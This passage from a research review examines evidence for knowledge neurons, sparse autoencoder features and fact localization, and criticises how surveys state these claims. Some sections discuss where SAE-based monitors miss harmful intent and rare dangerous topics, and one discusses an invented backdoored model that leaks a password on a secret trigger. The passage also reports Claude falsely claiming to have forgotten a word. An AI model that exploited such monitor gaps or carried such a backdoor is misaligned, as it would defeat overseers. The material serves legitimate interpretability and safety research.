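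These percentages depend on the threshold, so they don't directly measure how many facts lack a fixed location. The scores are more informative. In LLaMA3-8b, they averaged 0.03 for the inconsistent facts and only 0.16 to 0.19 even for the "consistent" ones, which means that at most about one neuron in five was identified for more than one wording. Some of this variation could be noise in the attribution methods, which is one reason Chen and colleagues later tested the neurons by editing.

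They erased facts by setting the weights of selected neurons to zero. The results for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, on scales from 0 to 1 where higher is better, were as follows:

| Neurons erased | Success on the original wording | Success on other wordings | Unrelated answers preserved | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those found for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those found for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
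| Those with high and steady scores across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Erasing the neurons for one wording had almost no effect on the others. For consistent facts, success on other wordings was 0.30. Erasing every neuron found for any wording did affect the other wordings, but it badly damaged the model.

Chen and colleagues conclude that for inconsistent facts, knowledge neurons are associated with the query rather than the fact. They add that attention selects which neurons a query uses. When they weakened the strongest attention scores for a query, that query's neurons became much less active, while the neurons for other wordings hardly changed. They call this account "query localization" and regard the original assumption as a simplification of it.

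The last row of the table, which reports the paper's own improved editing method, complicates this conclusion. The method favours neurons that score highly on all wordings and vary little between them. These neurons did nearly as well on other wordings as on the original, even though the facts were supposedly inconsistent. Some neurons therefore seem to matter to a fact however someone asks about it, and a filter much like the one Dai and colleagues used can find them. But the results do show that the neurons found with one prompt are not the fact's only neurons.

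### Refinements since 2025

*Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) keeps the idea of knowledge neurons but changes the method, adapting it to Llama-2-7B by turning questions into multiple-choice ones. On questions from school subjects, changing the neurons this method found affected unrelated questions as much as the intended ones. Many of these neurons were shared across all sorts of questions, and some were linked to option letters or words such as "the". Once the shared neurons were discounted, the effect on the intended questions was 4.4 times as large as on unrelated ones when the remaining neurons were boosted, and 5.6 times as large when they were suppressed. This supports Balogh's point that general-purpose neurons often score highly, but it also suggests that more specific neurons exist.

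Redundancy may be another reason suppressing a few neurons rarely removes an answer. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for separate groups of neurons that can each express the same fact in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b. Suppressing all but one of the groups typically lowered the answer's probability by less than 20%, while suppressing all of them lowered it by roughly 40–60%. They describe the groups as able to "store identical facts", but their definition only requires that each group can express the fact by itself.

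The term has also broadened. *DART-ing Through the Drift* (2026), a paper on making models smaller, uses "knowledge neurons" for neurons that are useful across a whole subject area. The view that language models store facts in their MLP layers is still common. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites the work of Dai, Meng and others as "strong empirical evidence" for it.

Perhaps the best recent evidence for the role of single neurons comes from *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), which looks for neurons that respond to a person or thing rather than a fact. In Qwen2.5-7B, it found "entity cells" in early layers that kept responding to the same entity across aliases, misspellings and languages. For many entities, activating the right cell at a placeholder word let the model recall facts about the entity, while activating the wrong cell did not. Such a neuron would work more like an address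 that later layers use to look up facts than like a stored fact. The six other models in the study also had candidate cells, but the causal evidence for them was weaker.

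## Monosemantic features

Balogh's results suggest that a single neuron is often not a sensible unit to study, although knowledge-neuron methods assume that it is. Since 2023, many researchers have looked for meaning in features instead, which are usually directions that combine many neurons. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), and the best-known claim about its features is that they are monosemantic, meaning each responds to one recognisable concept.

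### Why neurons have several meanings

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in a vision model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are polysemantic, and researchers can infer little about what the model is processing from the fact that one is active.

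One possible cause is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. Suppose a model has a vector of only two numbers but needs to represent three concepts. It could use three directions, 120 degrees apart:

bridges = (1, 0), France = (−0.5, 0.87), sarcasm = (−0.5, −0.87)

Multiplying the vector by a concept's direction and setting negative results to zero gives the strength of that concept. If the text is only about a bridge, the vector is (1, 0), which gives 1 for bridges and 0 for the other two. If bridges and France are both present, each gets about 0.5 and sarcasm stays at 0. But if all three are present, the directions cancel out and the vector is (0, 0). Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at once, which is plausible for language, since most texts mention neither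 bridges nor France. The drawback is that neither number in the vector represents a single concept. The first, for example, changes with all three.

Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent polysemantic neurons by training models in which very few neurons could be active, in some cases only one at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic. A simple example with one neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by a different word, shows why. If the neuron fires in one situation, the model predicts that word with certainty but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires in two situations, the model always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Training favours the neuron that fires in two situations because its loss is lower.

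### How a sparse autoencoder works

If researchers can't train a model whose neurons each respond to a single concept, they can try to separate the concepts in its activations afterwards. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that takes in one of the model's activation vectors, x, and outputs an approximation of it, x̂. In between, it represents x with a long list of features, only a few of which should be active.

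The encoder calculates how active each feature is. For feature i, this is

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction, dᵢ, by its activity and adds up the results:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training adjusts all the directions and constants to reduce a loss with two terms. If every dᵢ has length 1, the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

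The first term measures how badly the SAE reconstructs the vector. The second penalizes total feature activity, which pushes most features to zero. λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

Suppose x is (3, 1), where the first number reflects mathematical text and the second reflects the word "the". With λ = 0.5 and the constants ignored, three possible descriptions compare as follows:

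| Active features | Reconstruction | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mathematics" at 3 and "the" at 1 | (3, 1) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| "Mathematics" at 3 only | (3, 0) | 1 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| "The in mathematics" at 3.16 | (3, 1) | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

With λ = 2, the first two losses become 8 and 7, so dropping "the" gives a lower loss than keeping both separate features. But the combined feature has the lowest loss in either case, because one diagonal step is shorter than two steps at right angles. The penalty can therefore favour narrow combinations over the simpler concepts that make them up.

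Real SAEs find such combinations. One of the larger dictionaries (sets of features) that Bricken and colleagues trained had over a hundred features that mainly responded to "the" in different contexts. They considered whether the penalty had caused this but thought the model itself probably treated some of these cases separately, since different nouns follow "the" in physics and in mathematics.

Training produces a numbered list of features. The loss has no term for what a feature means, so people or language models then have to work out what each one responds to, if anything.

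### The one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer whose MLP has 512 neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion of the MLP's activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and analysed one with 4,096 features in most detail. They left out 168 features that were never active on 100 million examples and 292 that were almost never active.

One of the researchers rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if one sees only the texts that activate them most, so the ratings covered the full range of activation strengths. The median score for features was 12, and Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median for neurons was 0, meaning that the rater could not even guess what they represented. The difference is large, but it rests on one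 rater, who was also an author.

The gap was smaller in a larger automated test. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron, then used the explanation to pick out which words that feature or neuron made the small model more likely to produce. Claude's accuracy averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Towards Monosemanticity* also examined a few features closely. One responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron matched the feature, and the one with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

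### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic had released two months earlier. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. Over a sample of 10 million tokens, 2% of the features in the smallest SAE and 65% of those in the largest were never active.

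The most famous feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated about 1,000 activations each of this feature and three others on how well they matched the feature's description. Strong activations matched well, but weak ones matched less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

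The researchers had picked these four features for their simple meanings. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a reissue of the same paper, also includes a fairer comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons. The features were significantly more interpretable on average. Most features also had no close match among the neurons. In a random sample, 82% had a correlation of 0.3 or less with their most similar neuron.

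Templeton and colleagues tested whether features affect what the model writes by fixing individual features at unusually high or low values. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, Claude described itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to code that adds numbers. When they set it to five times its maximum and asked for the output of a program that multiplied 1 by 2, Claude answered 3 and said that the program returned the sum.

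These tests are better evidence than they may seem, because the researchers had interpreted each feature only from the text that activated it, and its effects could easily have failed to match that interpretation. But five or ten times the maximum is far outside the model's normal range, so an effect there does not show how much the feature matters in ordinary use.

### Four claims in one word

"Monosemantic features" can suggest at least four things about a model, and the two Anthropic papers support them to very different degrees.

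| Claim | Position in the original papers |
|---|---|
| Features are more monosemantic than neurons | Bricken and colleagues call this their most important claim |
| Each feature has one meaning | Bricken and colleagues do not believe their features are "completely monosemantic" |
| Features are the model's own units | Bricken and colleagues take an "agnostic position" |
| Features cover what the model does | *Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that its dictionaries are probably "orders of magnitude short" |

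*Towards monosemanticity*, Anthropic's short web summary of the 2023 paper, also compares features only with neurons. It describes features as "better units of analysis than individual neurons", which leaves open whether other units would be better still.

### Are features more monosemantic than neurons?

Both papers found that they are, using human and automated ratings. Researchers have since mostly questioned what the ratings mean, rather than the comparison itself.

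In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. The random copies have learned nothing, so their features should not represent learned concepts. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE, then used it to judge which highlighted tokens in a set of texts were correctly highlighted.

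In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance when each token was given a new random vector every time it appeared, so the test was not one that anything would pass. In the smaller models, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. This result fits an earlier check by Bricken and colleagues, who shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and found few features they could interpret beyond those that responded to a single token.

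Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores did not capture. Features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. This is what one would expect if the trained model were combining words into more abstract concepts. A feature that fires only on the word "file" is monosemantic and easy to explain, but it reveals almost nothing about what a model has learned. The researchers stress that their result does not mean SAEs find nothing real in trained models.

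In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three kinds of baseline. The first had a decoder fixed at random directions. The second had a fixed random encoder, so the texts that activated each feature were largely random. The third had decoder directions that could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

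| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These numbers cast doubt on earlier uses of such scores to show that an SAE worked. But some part of each baseline still learns, and the 0.8 limit allows considerable movement. A direction that starts out unrelated to a real feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it while staying within the limit, whereas unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions usually have a similarity close to zero. The baselines may therefore score well partly because they have learned something. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures are not enough to certify that an SAE has found meaningful features, and this holds whether or not learning explains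 part of the baselines' scores.

### Does each feature have one meaning?

Features look most monosemantic when they are strongly active. Only 25% of the tokens that barely activated the Arabic feature were in Arabic script, compared with 98% of those that activated it strongly. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned direction might be at a slight angle to the correct one, which would mainly affect weak activations. Weak activations have less effect on the model's output, so the low percentage is less of a problem than it seems, but a monitor that raised an alarm at any activation, however weak, would often be wrong.

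A second difficulty is that the number of meanings depends on the size of the dictionary. In the 2023 paper, a dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Researchers call this feature splitting. It doesn't make the original feature polysemantic in the way that the neuron for citations and Korean text was, but it means that "one meaning" can be broad or narrow.

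Splitting can also leave gaps in the more general feature, a problem known as feature absorption. An SAE might have one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, the sparsity penalty is lower if the specific feature also carries that information and the general one stays off. The general feature then responds to most words that start with S but skips "short" for no obvious reason. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate the general feature would not notice the gap, because they would all fit the description.

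Checking for such gaps requires measuring a feature's sensitivity, or how reliably it responds when its concept is present. Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring this on a large scale. They did check that the Golden Gate Bridge feature was active on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. That result is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about the millions of other features.

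### Are features the model's own units?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) always produces features, whether or not the model uses anything like them. Joshi and colleagues point out that a trained SAE provides a sparse set of directions that reconstructs the data well, but that this does not show these are the only such directions.

One way to test this is to train again and see whether the same features appear. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer models that differed only in their random starting weights and gave each its own SAE. They then matched each of the first model's features to the one in the second model with the most similar activity. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This was one reason they thought features might exist beyond individual models, though half of the features had no match with a correlation above 0.72.

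Larger dictionaries have been less consistent across training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point. With 131,000 features on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of features appeared in both runs. The two results used different models and ways of matching features, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Feature splitting may explain part of the difference, since a large dictionary can divide a broad concept in many equally good ways. Even so, most of those 131,000 features are unlikely to be units that any good method would find.

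A single feature can also have parts. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the directions a first one had learned, and it split a feature for Einstein into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Either description might be useful, but the SAE's training does not show which one the model uses.

Korznikov and colleagues tested directly whether SAEs recover true features, using artificial data whose features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated each vector by adding up about 20 of them. They then gave four SAE designs the correct number of features and level of sparsity, neither of which is known for a real model. When all the features were equally common, three of the designs captured about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth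 design, TopK, found 99.9%, so the task was possible.

They then made some features much more common than others, which is closer to real language. All four designs now captured about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. The artificial data follow the superposition hypothesis exactly, which should make the task easier for SAEs than it is with a language model, at least in that respect. Capturing at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet therefore doesn't guarantee that its SAEs found the right features.

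The best evidence for the claim is the effect that features have on the model's output. An SAE is trained only on the model's activity, not its output, so its training could not have made the Arabic feature promote Arabic characters or the addition feature turn multiplication into addition. These directions are connected to something the model uses. But many nearby directions might have passed the same tests, and a direction can have the right effect without being one of the parts the model builds its answer from.

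### Do features cover what the model does?

When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's activity with the SAE's reconstruction, the reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. Their largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. They warn against reading too much into such percentages, because the last few percentage points may depend on a very large number of rare features.

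Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, and many of the streets in them. But researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest SAE.

Rarity seems to be the main reason some concepts lack their own feature. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, concepts that appeared more often in the training text were more likely to have one. In the largest SAE, which had about 12 million working features, a concept that appeared about once in 12 million words or word pieces had a 50% chance. At that rate, a concept that appears once in a billion would need an SAE with about a billion working features to have the same chance. Several features together can still represent a concept that has none of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City.

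*Scaling Monosemanticity* says that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more computing power than training Claude itself. The paper's SAEs covered only the middle of the model, so they could not capture features that it builds up in later layers. They also could not show how attention determines what moves from one word to another. Missing features are a particular problem for monitoring, because dangerous topics that are rare in an SAE's training text are among the least likely to have their own features.

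### Comparisons with simpler methods

Korznikov and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 as evidence that SAEs have also disappointed on practical tasks. These tasks are a separate test because an imperfect dictionary could still be the best tool for them.

AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tested methods for detecting concepts in text and for steering Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B towards them. The simplest detection method takes the model's average activity on texts that contain the concept and subtracts its average on texts that don't. This method was among the best at detection, and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did much worse. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, fine-tuning came second, and SAEs were again far behind.

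Templeton and colleagues had found the opposite in a few case studies. They subtracted activity in much the same way, but mostly failed to steer Claude in cases where SAE features had succeeded. However, they gave the simple method only the one or few examples they had used to find the feature, and they cautioned that the result might not hold with more data. Both findings could be right, because an SAE does most of its learning before anyone names a concept, which helps more when examples are scarce.

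Some of the steering gap also came from choosing the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that the features that respond to a concept in the input are often not the ones that promote it in the output. Leaving out features with little effect on the output made SAE steering two to three times as effective, and competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples.

In the other study, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They trained classifiers on some kinds of request and tested them on others. A linear probe trained directly on the model's activations was almost perfect. A classifier using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. One using about 20 features fitted them well but did clearly worse than the probe on new kinds of request. Training the SAEs further on conversations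 closed only about half the gap.

The DeepMind team also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activity. This probe also did worse on new kinds of request, so the SAE had probably discarded information about harmful intent. This is more direct evidence of incomplete coverage than a missing feature for a London borough, because it concerns something people would want to monitor. The team lowered the priority of SAE research but still thought SAEs could be useful for exploring a model or finding problems in a dataset.

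### The method in late 2026

Several newer designs address particular faults. A penalty on activity makes an SAE understate how active its features are, an error called shrinkage. In the example with λ = 0.5, activities of 2.75 and 0.75 would give a lower loss than the correct 3 and 1. Gated SAEs reduce shrinkage by deciding separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by training small dictionaries inside larger ones, so that general features have to remain useful by themselves. But fixing one fault does not guarantee that an SAE finds the right features. Matryoshka was one of the three designs that recovered only 7–9% of the features in the more realistic artificial test.

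Another reply is that comparisons with simpler methods test SAEs on the wrong task. To build a probe for harmful intent, a researcher has to know in advance that harmful intent matters. Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. Templeton and colleagues found an example when they asked Claude to forget a word. Claude claimed to have forgotten it, which is impossible for a transformer while the word is still in its input. One of the features active just before the answer was for internal conflicts and dilemmas, and they say they might not have thought to look for it. When they set this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget it.

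That example covers only one prompt, and the label "internal conflict" may overstate what the feature represents. But for this kind of work, a feature only has to give researchers an idea worth testing. If they then check the idea by other means, it matters less whether another SAE would have found the same feature.

SAEs remain in wide use, and researchers have become more specific about their faults. A November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues covers unused and duplicate features, splitting, absorption and instability between training runs. It treats SAEs as one family of methods alongside transcoders, which learn to imitate an MLP layer's computation, and crosscoders, which learn features shared across layers. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team, which did the most to popularize SAEs, was shifting from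 fully explaining networks to nearer-term safety work.

Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. both recommend that future studies routinely include a random baseline. If a paper reports an interpretability score of 0.90, readers could then see whether a partly random SAE would have scored 0.87.

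## How surveys state the three claims

Most people who wonder whether a language model stores its facts in particular layers will look it up in a survey rather than read the original papers. Four surveys that appeared between March 2023 and November 2026 give some idea of what they will find. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2023) follows knowledge through a model from training to use. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) and the November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues are both about what interpretability can do for safety. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (April 2026 version) is a practical guide to improving models by changing their internals.

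The four differ in date, length and purpose, which makes them useful to compare, but they are far too few to show how common any wording is across surveys.

### Eleven statements compared

The table gives each survey's wording of each claim, taken from a passage that presents the work. "Nearby" means in the same subsection. The main challenge to ROME comes from Hase and colleagues, the one to knowledge neurons from Niu and colleagues, and the one to SAEs from Heap and colleagues. Cao and colleagues wrote before *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared, so their survey has only two entries.

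| Claim | Survey | Wording | Qualification nearby? | Main challenge cited nearby? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Cao and colleagues | Experiments "demonstrate" that middle MLP layers play "a decisive role" | No, but there is one in the subsection on editing | No |
| ROME | *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* | Patching helps with "understanding the storage and processing of factual information" | Yes, about patching in general | No |
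| ROME | *Locate, Steer, and Improve* | Meng and colleagues "revealed" that recall "relies on two distinct localized mechanisms" | Only about computing cost | No |
| ROME | Barez and colleagues | Tracing finds "the place that stores this faulty association" | Only about side effects and misuse | No, but section 3.7 cites it |
| Knowledge neurons | Cao and colleagues | Dai and colleagues "hypothesize" that the neurons are in MLP layers | The verb is one | Not yet published |
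| Knowledge neurons | *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* | Analysing neurons "can give insights into a network's functionality" | Yes, neurons are often polysemantic | No |
| Knowledge neurons | *Locate, Steer, and Improve* | Gradients can rank neurons "by their local influence" on an output | The wording is one | No |
| Knowledge neurons | Barez and colleagues | Dai and colleagues "found that factual knowledge associations are stored" in MLP layers | Yes, localization is a "starting point" | No |
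| SAEs | *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* | "A solution attempt" for polysemantic neurons | Yes, "if successful" | Not yet published |
| SAEs | *Locate, Steer, and Improve* | "A principled method" that yields "monosemantic features" | Yes, a paragraph on challenges | No |
| SAEs | Barez and colleagues | SAEs "extract monosemantic features from polysemantic model activations" | Briefly, about training problems | No, but section 3.5 cites it |

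None of the eleven subsections cites the main challenge to the claim it states. In two cases the challenge did not exist yet, and in two others Barez and colleagues cite it elsewhere. Most of the subsections include a qualification, but often about something else, such as how much computing a method needs or whether an edit disturbs other facts. A reader can therefore think they know the claim's limits without learning that anyone disputes it.

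### Facts in layers

Whether these sentences are fair depends partly on which part of the original paper one compares them with. Meng and colleagues "posit" a storage mechanism in the body of their paper, but write in the published abstract that their results "confirm an important role" for middle MLP layers.

Cao and colleagues write "a decisive role", which is stronger than "an important role". The word probably came from Meng and colleagues' abstract, which describes causal tracing as a way to find "decisive" neuron activations. Cao and colleagues also write that Meng and colleagues identified "knowledge neurons", which is Dai and colleagues' term. The abstract's mention of neuron activations makes this an easy mistake, but Meng and colleagues did not single out any neuron in their experiments. They restored whole vectors, or the contributions of ten neighbouring layers at once.

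*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* assumes that models store information, as the original abstract does. Its chapter on safety goes further, saying that interpretability "may prevent" misuse by "locating and erasing sensitive information" that a model has stored, and cites Meng and colleagues as one of two sources. The "may" applies only to preventing misuse. The chapter presents it as settled that researchers can locate and erase a piece of information. Meng and colleagues replaced true answers with false ones but did not test whether the old answers were gone, so neither their abstract nor the body of their paper supports "erasing". This simplification is easy to miss because the hedge makes the sentence look cautious.

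*Locate, Steer, and Improve* takes the strong verb "revealed" from Meng and colleagues' first abstract, but the surrounding passage is stronger than anything in the original. It calls causal attribution, the family of methods that includes causal tracing, "the gold standard for localization", and states that patching can "localize exactly where" information such as factual knowledge enters a model or changes. One of the citations for this is to Zhang and Nanda, who found that the peak in Meng and colleagues' results barely stood out when the prompt was corrupted in a different way. The citation may be meant only as an example of patching, but as support for "exactly" it comes close to what Greenberg called citation diversion. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* uses the same paper much better, to explain why the choice of corruption matters, and then warns about interpreting the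 results.

The survey also changes some details. In its account of causal tracing, adding noise to "Space Needle" means that "the specific knowledge is erased from the model's computation". The noise only hides which landmark the prompt is about and doesn't change the weights. A caption places the processing of facts in "early MLP layers", although the MLP effect in GPT-2 XL peaked around layer 17 of 48.

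The only limitation the survey lists for causal attribution is that it takes a lot of computation, since each part of the model needs a separate run. This limitation is real, but a reader who sees no others will assume that someone with enough computers could find out for certain where a fact is stored. The survey is more careful about magnitude analysis, which needs less computation and ranks parts of a model by how large their values are. It warns that a part can be highly active without being necessary for the behaviour. It gives no comparable warning that a part can have a large causal effect without being where the fact is stored, or the best place to change it.

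### Knowledge neurons and features

The surveys differ most on knowledge neurons. Cao and colleagues describe them as neurons "related to certain factual knowledge", which fairly summarises both the abstract and the body of Dai and colleagues' paper. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* mentions the paper only as one of nine citations for the statement that analysing neurons can give insights. This is very unlikely to mislead readers, but it doesn't describe what Dai and colleagues did.

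In its section on gradients, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* carefully describes the attribution scores as measures of local influence. An earlier section, though, cites Dai and colleagues for the idea that MLP layers write "retrieved knowledge" into the residual stream. It qualifies this idea with the phrase "often conceptualized as", which is accurate enough as a description of how researchers think.

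The strongest wording is in Barez and colleagues' section on localization. One sentence there says that Geva and colleagues "proposed" that MLP layers can act as key-value memories, Dai and colleagues "found" that facts are stored in them, and a third team "discovered" where in the weights the information mainly flows. Dai and colleagues looked for knowledge neurons only in MLP layers, so their results could not show that facts are stored there and not somewhere else. Their abstract calls the studies "preliminary", and the body of the paper presents storage as a hypothesis. "Found" is stronger than either description, and its place after "proposed" suggests that Dai and colleagues confirmed what Geva and colleagues had proposed, which they could not have done by looking only in MLP layers.

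The survey uses its most cautious verb for the finding by Geva and colleagues. Mor Geva, the paper's lead author, was also one of the survey's five senior advisers. This may explain the caution, since people who have worked on a claim tend to know what evidence it rests on, but it may also be a coincidence.

Descriptions of sparse autoencoders are generally better. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* calls them "a solution attempt" and explains what the dictionary would contain "if successful". It reports that features scored higher than neurons on tests of interpretability, which Bricken and colleagues considered their most important claim. A later section describes sparse autoencoders as "decomposing neural network activations into individual component features" without repeating the caution, but it refers readers back to the earlier section.

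*Locate, Steer, and Improve* presents SAEs as a way to "resolve" polysemantic neurons, which it says are "due to the phenomenon of superposition". Superposition is a hypothesis, and Bricken and colleagues did not believe that their features were completely monosemantic. The survey's long paragraph on challenges then covers features that are never active, the computation required and imperfect reconstruction, but not whether a different training run would find the same features or whether a partly random SAE would score nearly as well.

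That paragraph also misdescribes feature absorption. In absorption, a specific feature takes over and leaves gaps in the general one, but the paragraph says that broad, common features suppress more specific ones. Barez and colleagues describe the problem correctly. Someone who relied on the paragraph to check for absorption would look for missing specific features instead of gaps in general ones.

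### One survey, three sections

The survey by Barez and colleagues is the clearest example of how much a reader's impression depends on which section they read. It has 27 authors, including five senior advisers, and devotes many pages to the limits of interpretability. Three sections, beginning on pages 20, 80 and 116, discuss locating and changing facts.

Section 3.7 covers the limitations of mechanistic analysis. Citing Hase and colleagues, it states that identifying a mechanism, and even confirming it with causal tests, "does not automatically mean we can reliably control the corresponding behaviour". It adds that the success of an intervention depends on several factors besides the accuracy of the localization, including the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a model compensate when one is disabled.

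This is a useful warning, though a slightly odd summary of Hase and colleagues' result. Their edits successfully changed what the model said at almost every layer, whatever the traces showed. Although the passage is about incomplete explanations, it also describes the causal tracing finding as more precise than it was. It gives "This MLP retrieves factual knowledge about Paris" as an example of something that causal tracing has identified. Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single MLP layer usually had a negligible effect, and their main results were averages over many subjects.

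Section 9.2, on knowledge localization, says that Dai and colleagues found facts stored in MLP layers. It then cautions that models can hold information redundantly and that a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. It concludes that localization is "a useful starting point for mechanistic understanding, but not a self-contained analysis". All of this is right, but the caution is about explaining how a model works, while Hase and colleagues' challenge was about where to edit it. The chapter's introduction makes almost exactly the assumption they tested when it says that localization identifies "the components at which particular behaviours can be most effectively intervened upon".

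Section 13.2.2 teaches editing through an invented example. A web service runs on a model with a backdoor: when a prompt begins with a secret trigger, the model reveals the administrator's password. The goal is to make it end its reply instead. In the survey's account, ROME does this in three stages:

1. It runs the prompt normally and again with noise added.
2. It restores one MLP layer at a time in the noisy run and finds the layer that does most to bring the password back. This layer is "the place that stores this faulty association".
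3. It makes a rank-one change to the weights of that layer.

The third stage is a fair description of ROME, but the first two are not part of ROME as Meng and colleagues used it. They used averaged traces to choose one layer for the whole model, and the editing method itself doesn't need a trace. The example also adds noise to the whole prompt, whereas they corrupted only the subject. It restores one MLP layer at a time, which mostly showed nothing in their experiment. They tested ROME on simple facts about named subjects, so their results don't show whether it would remove a backdoor.

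Suppose an engineer follows this recipe anyway. The trace for one prompt peaks at layer 30, the engineer edits layer 30, and the password no longer appears. Given Hase and colleagues' results, an edit at layer 5 or layer 20 would probably have worked too, so the successful edit doesn't show that the password was in layer 30, even though such a result will usually seem to confirm the recipe. It may also give a false sense of security, because a model that has stopped giving an answer to one prompt may still give it to another. Barez and colleagues themselves say two pages earlier that conventional ways of removing knowledge often suppress it without eliminating it.

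| Section | What it teaches | What someone who read only this section might believe |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7, limitations | Finding a mechanism does not guarantee control | Researchers can find where a fact is but may not be able to change it |
| 9.2, localization | MLP layers store facts, and locating them is a first step | The location of facts is known, and what remains is to explain how they work |
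| 13.2.2, editing | ROME traces a prompt and edits the layer with the largest effect | To change a fact, find the layer that stores it and edit that layer |

The first of these beliefs is too pessimistic about editing, and the third is too optimistic about tracing. Someone who read all three sections could work out that something was wrong, but the survey does little to connect them. Sections 13.2.2 and 9.2 refer readers to each other, for causal tracing and editing respectively, but neither mentions section 3.7, where Hase and colleagues are cited. An engineer who followed every reference between the two sections would therefore never reach that citation.

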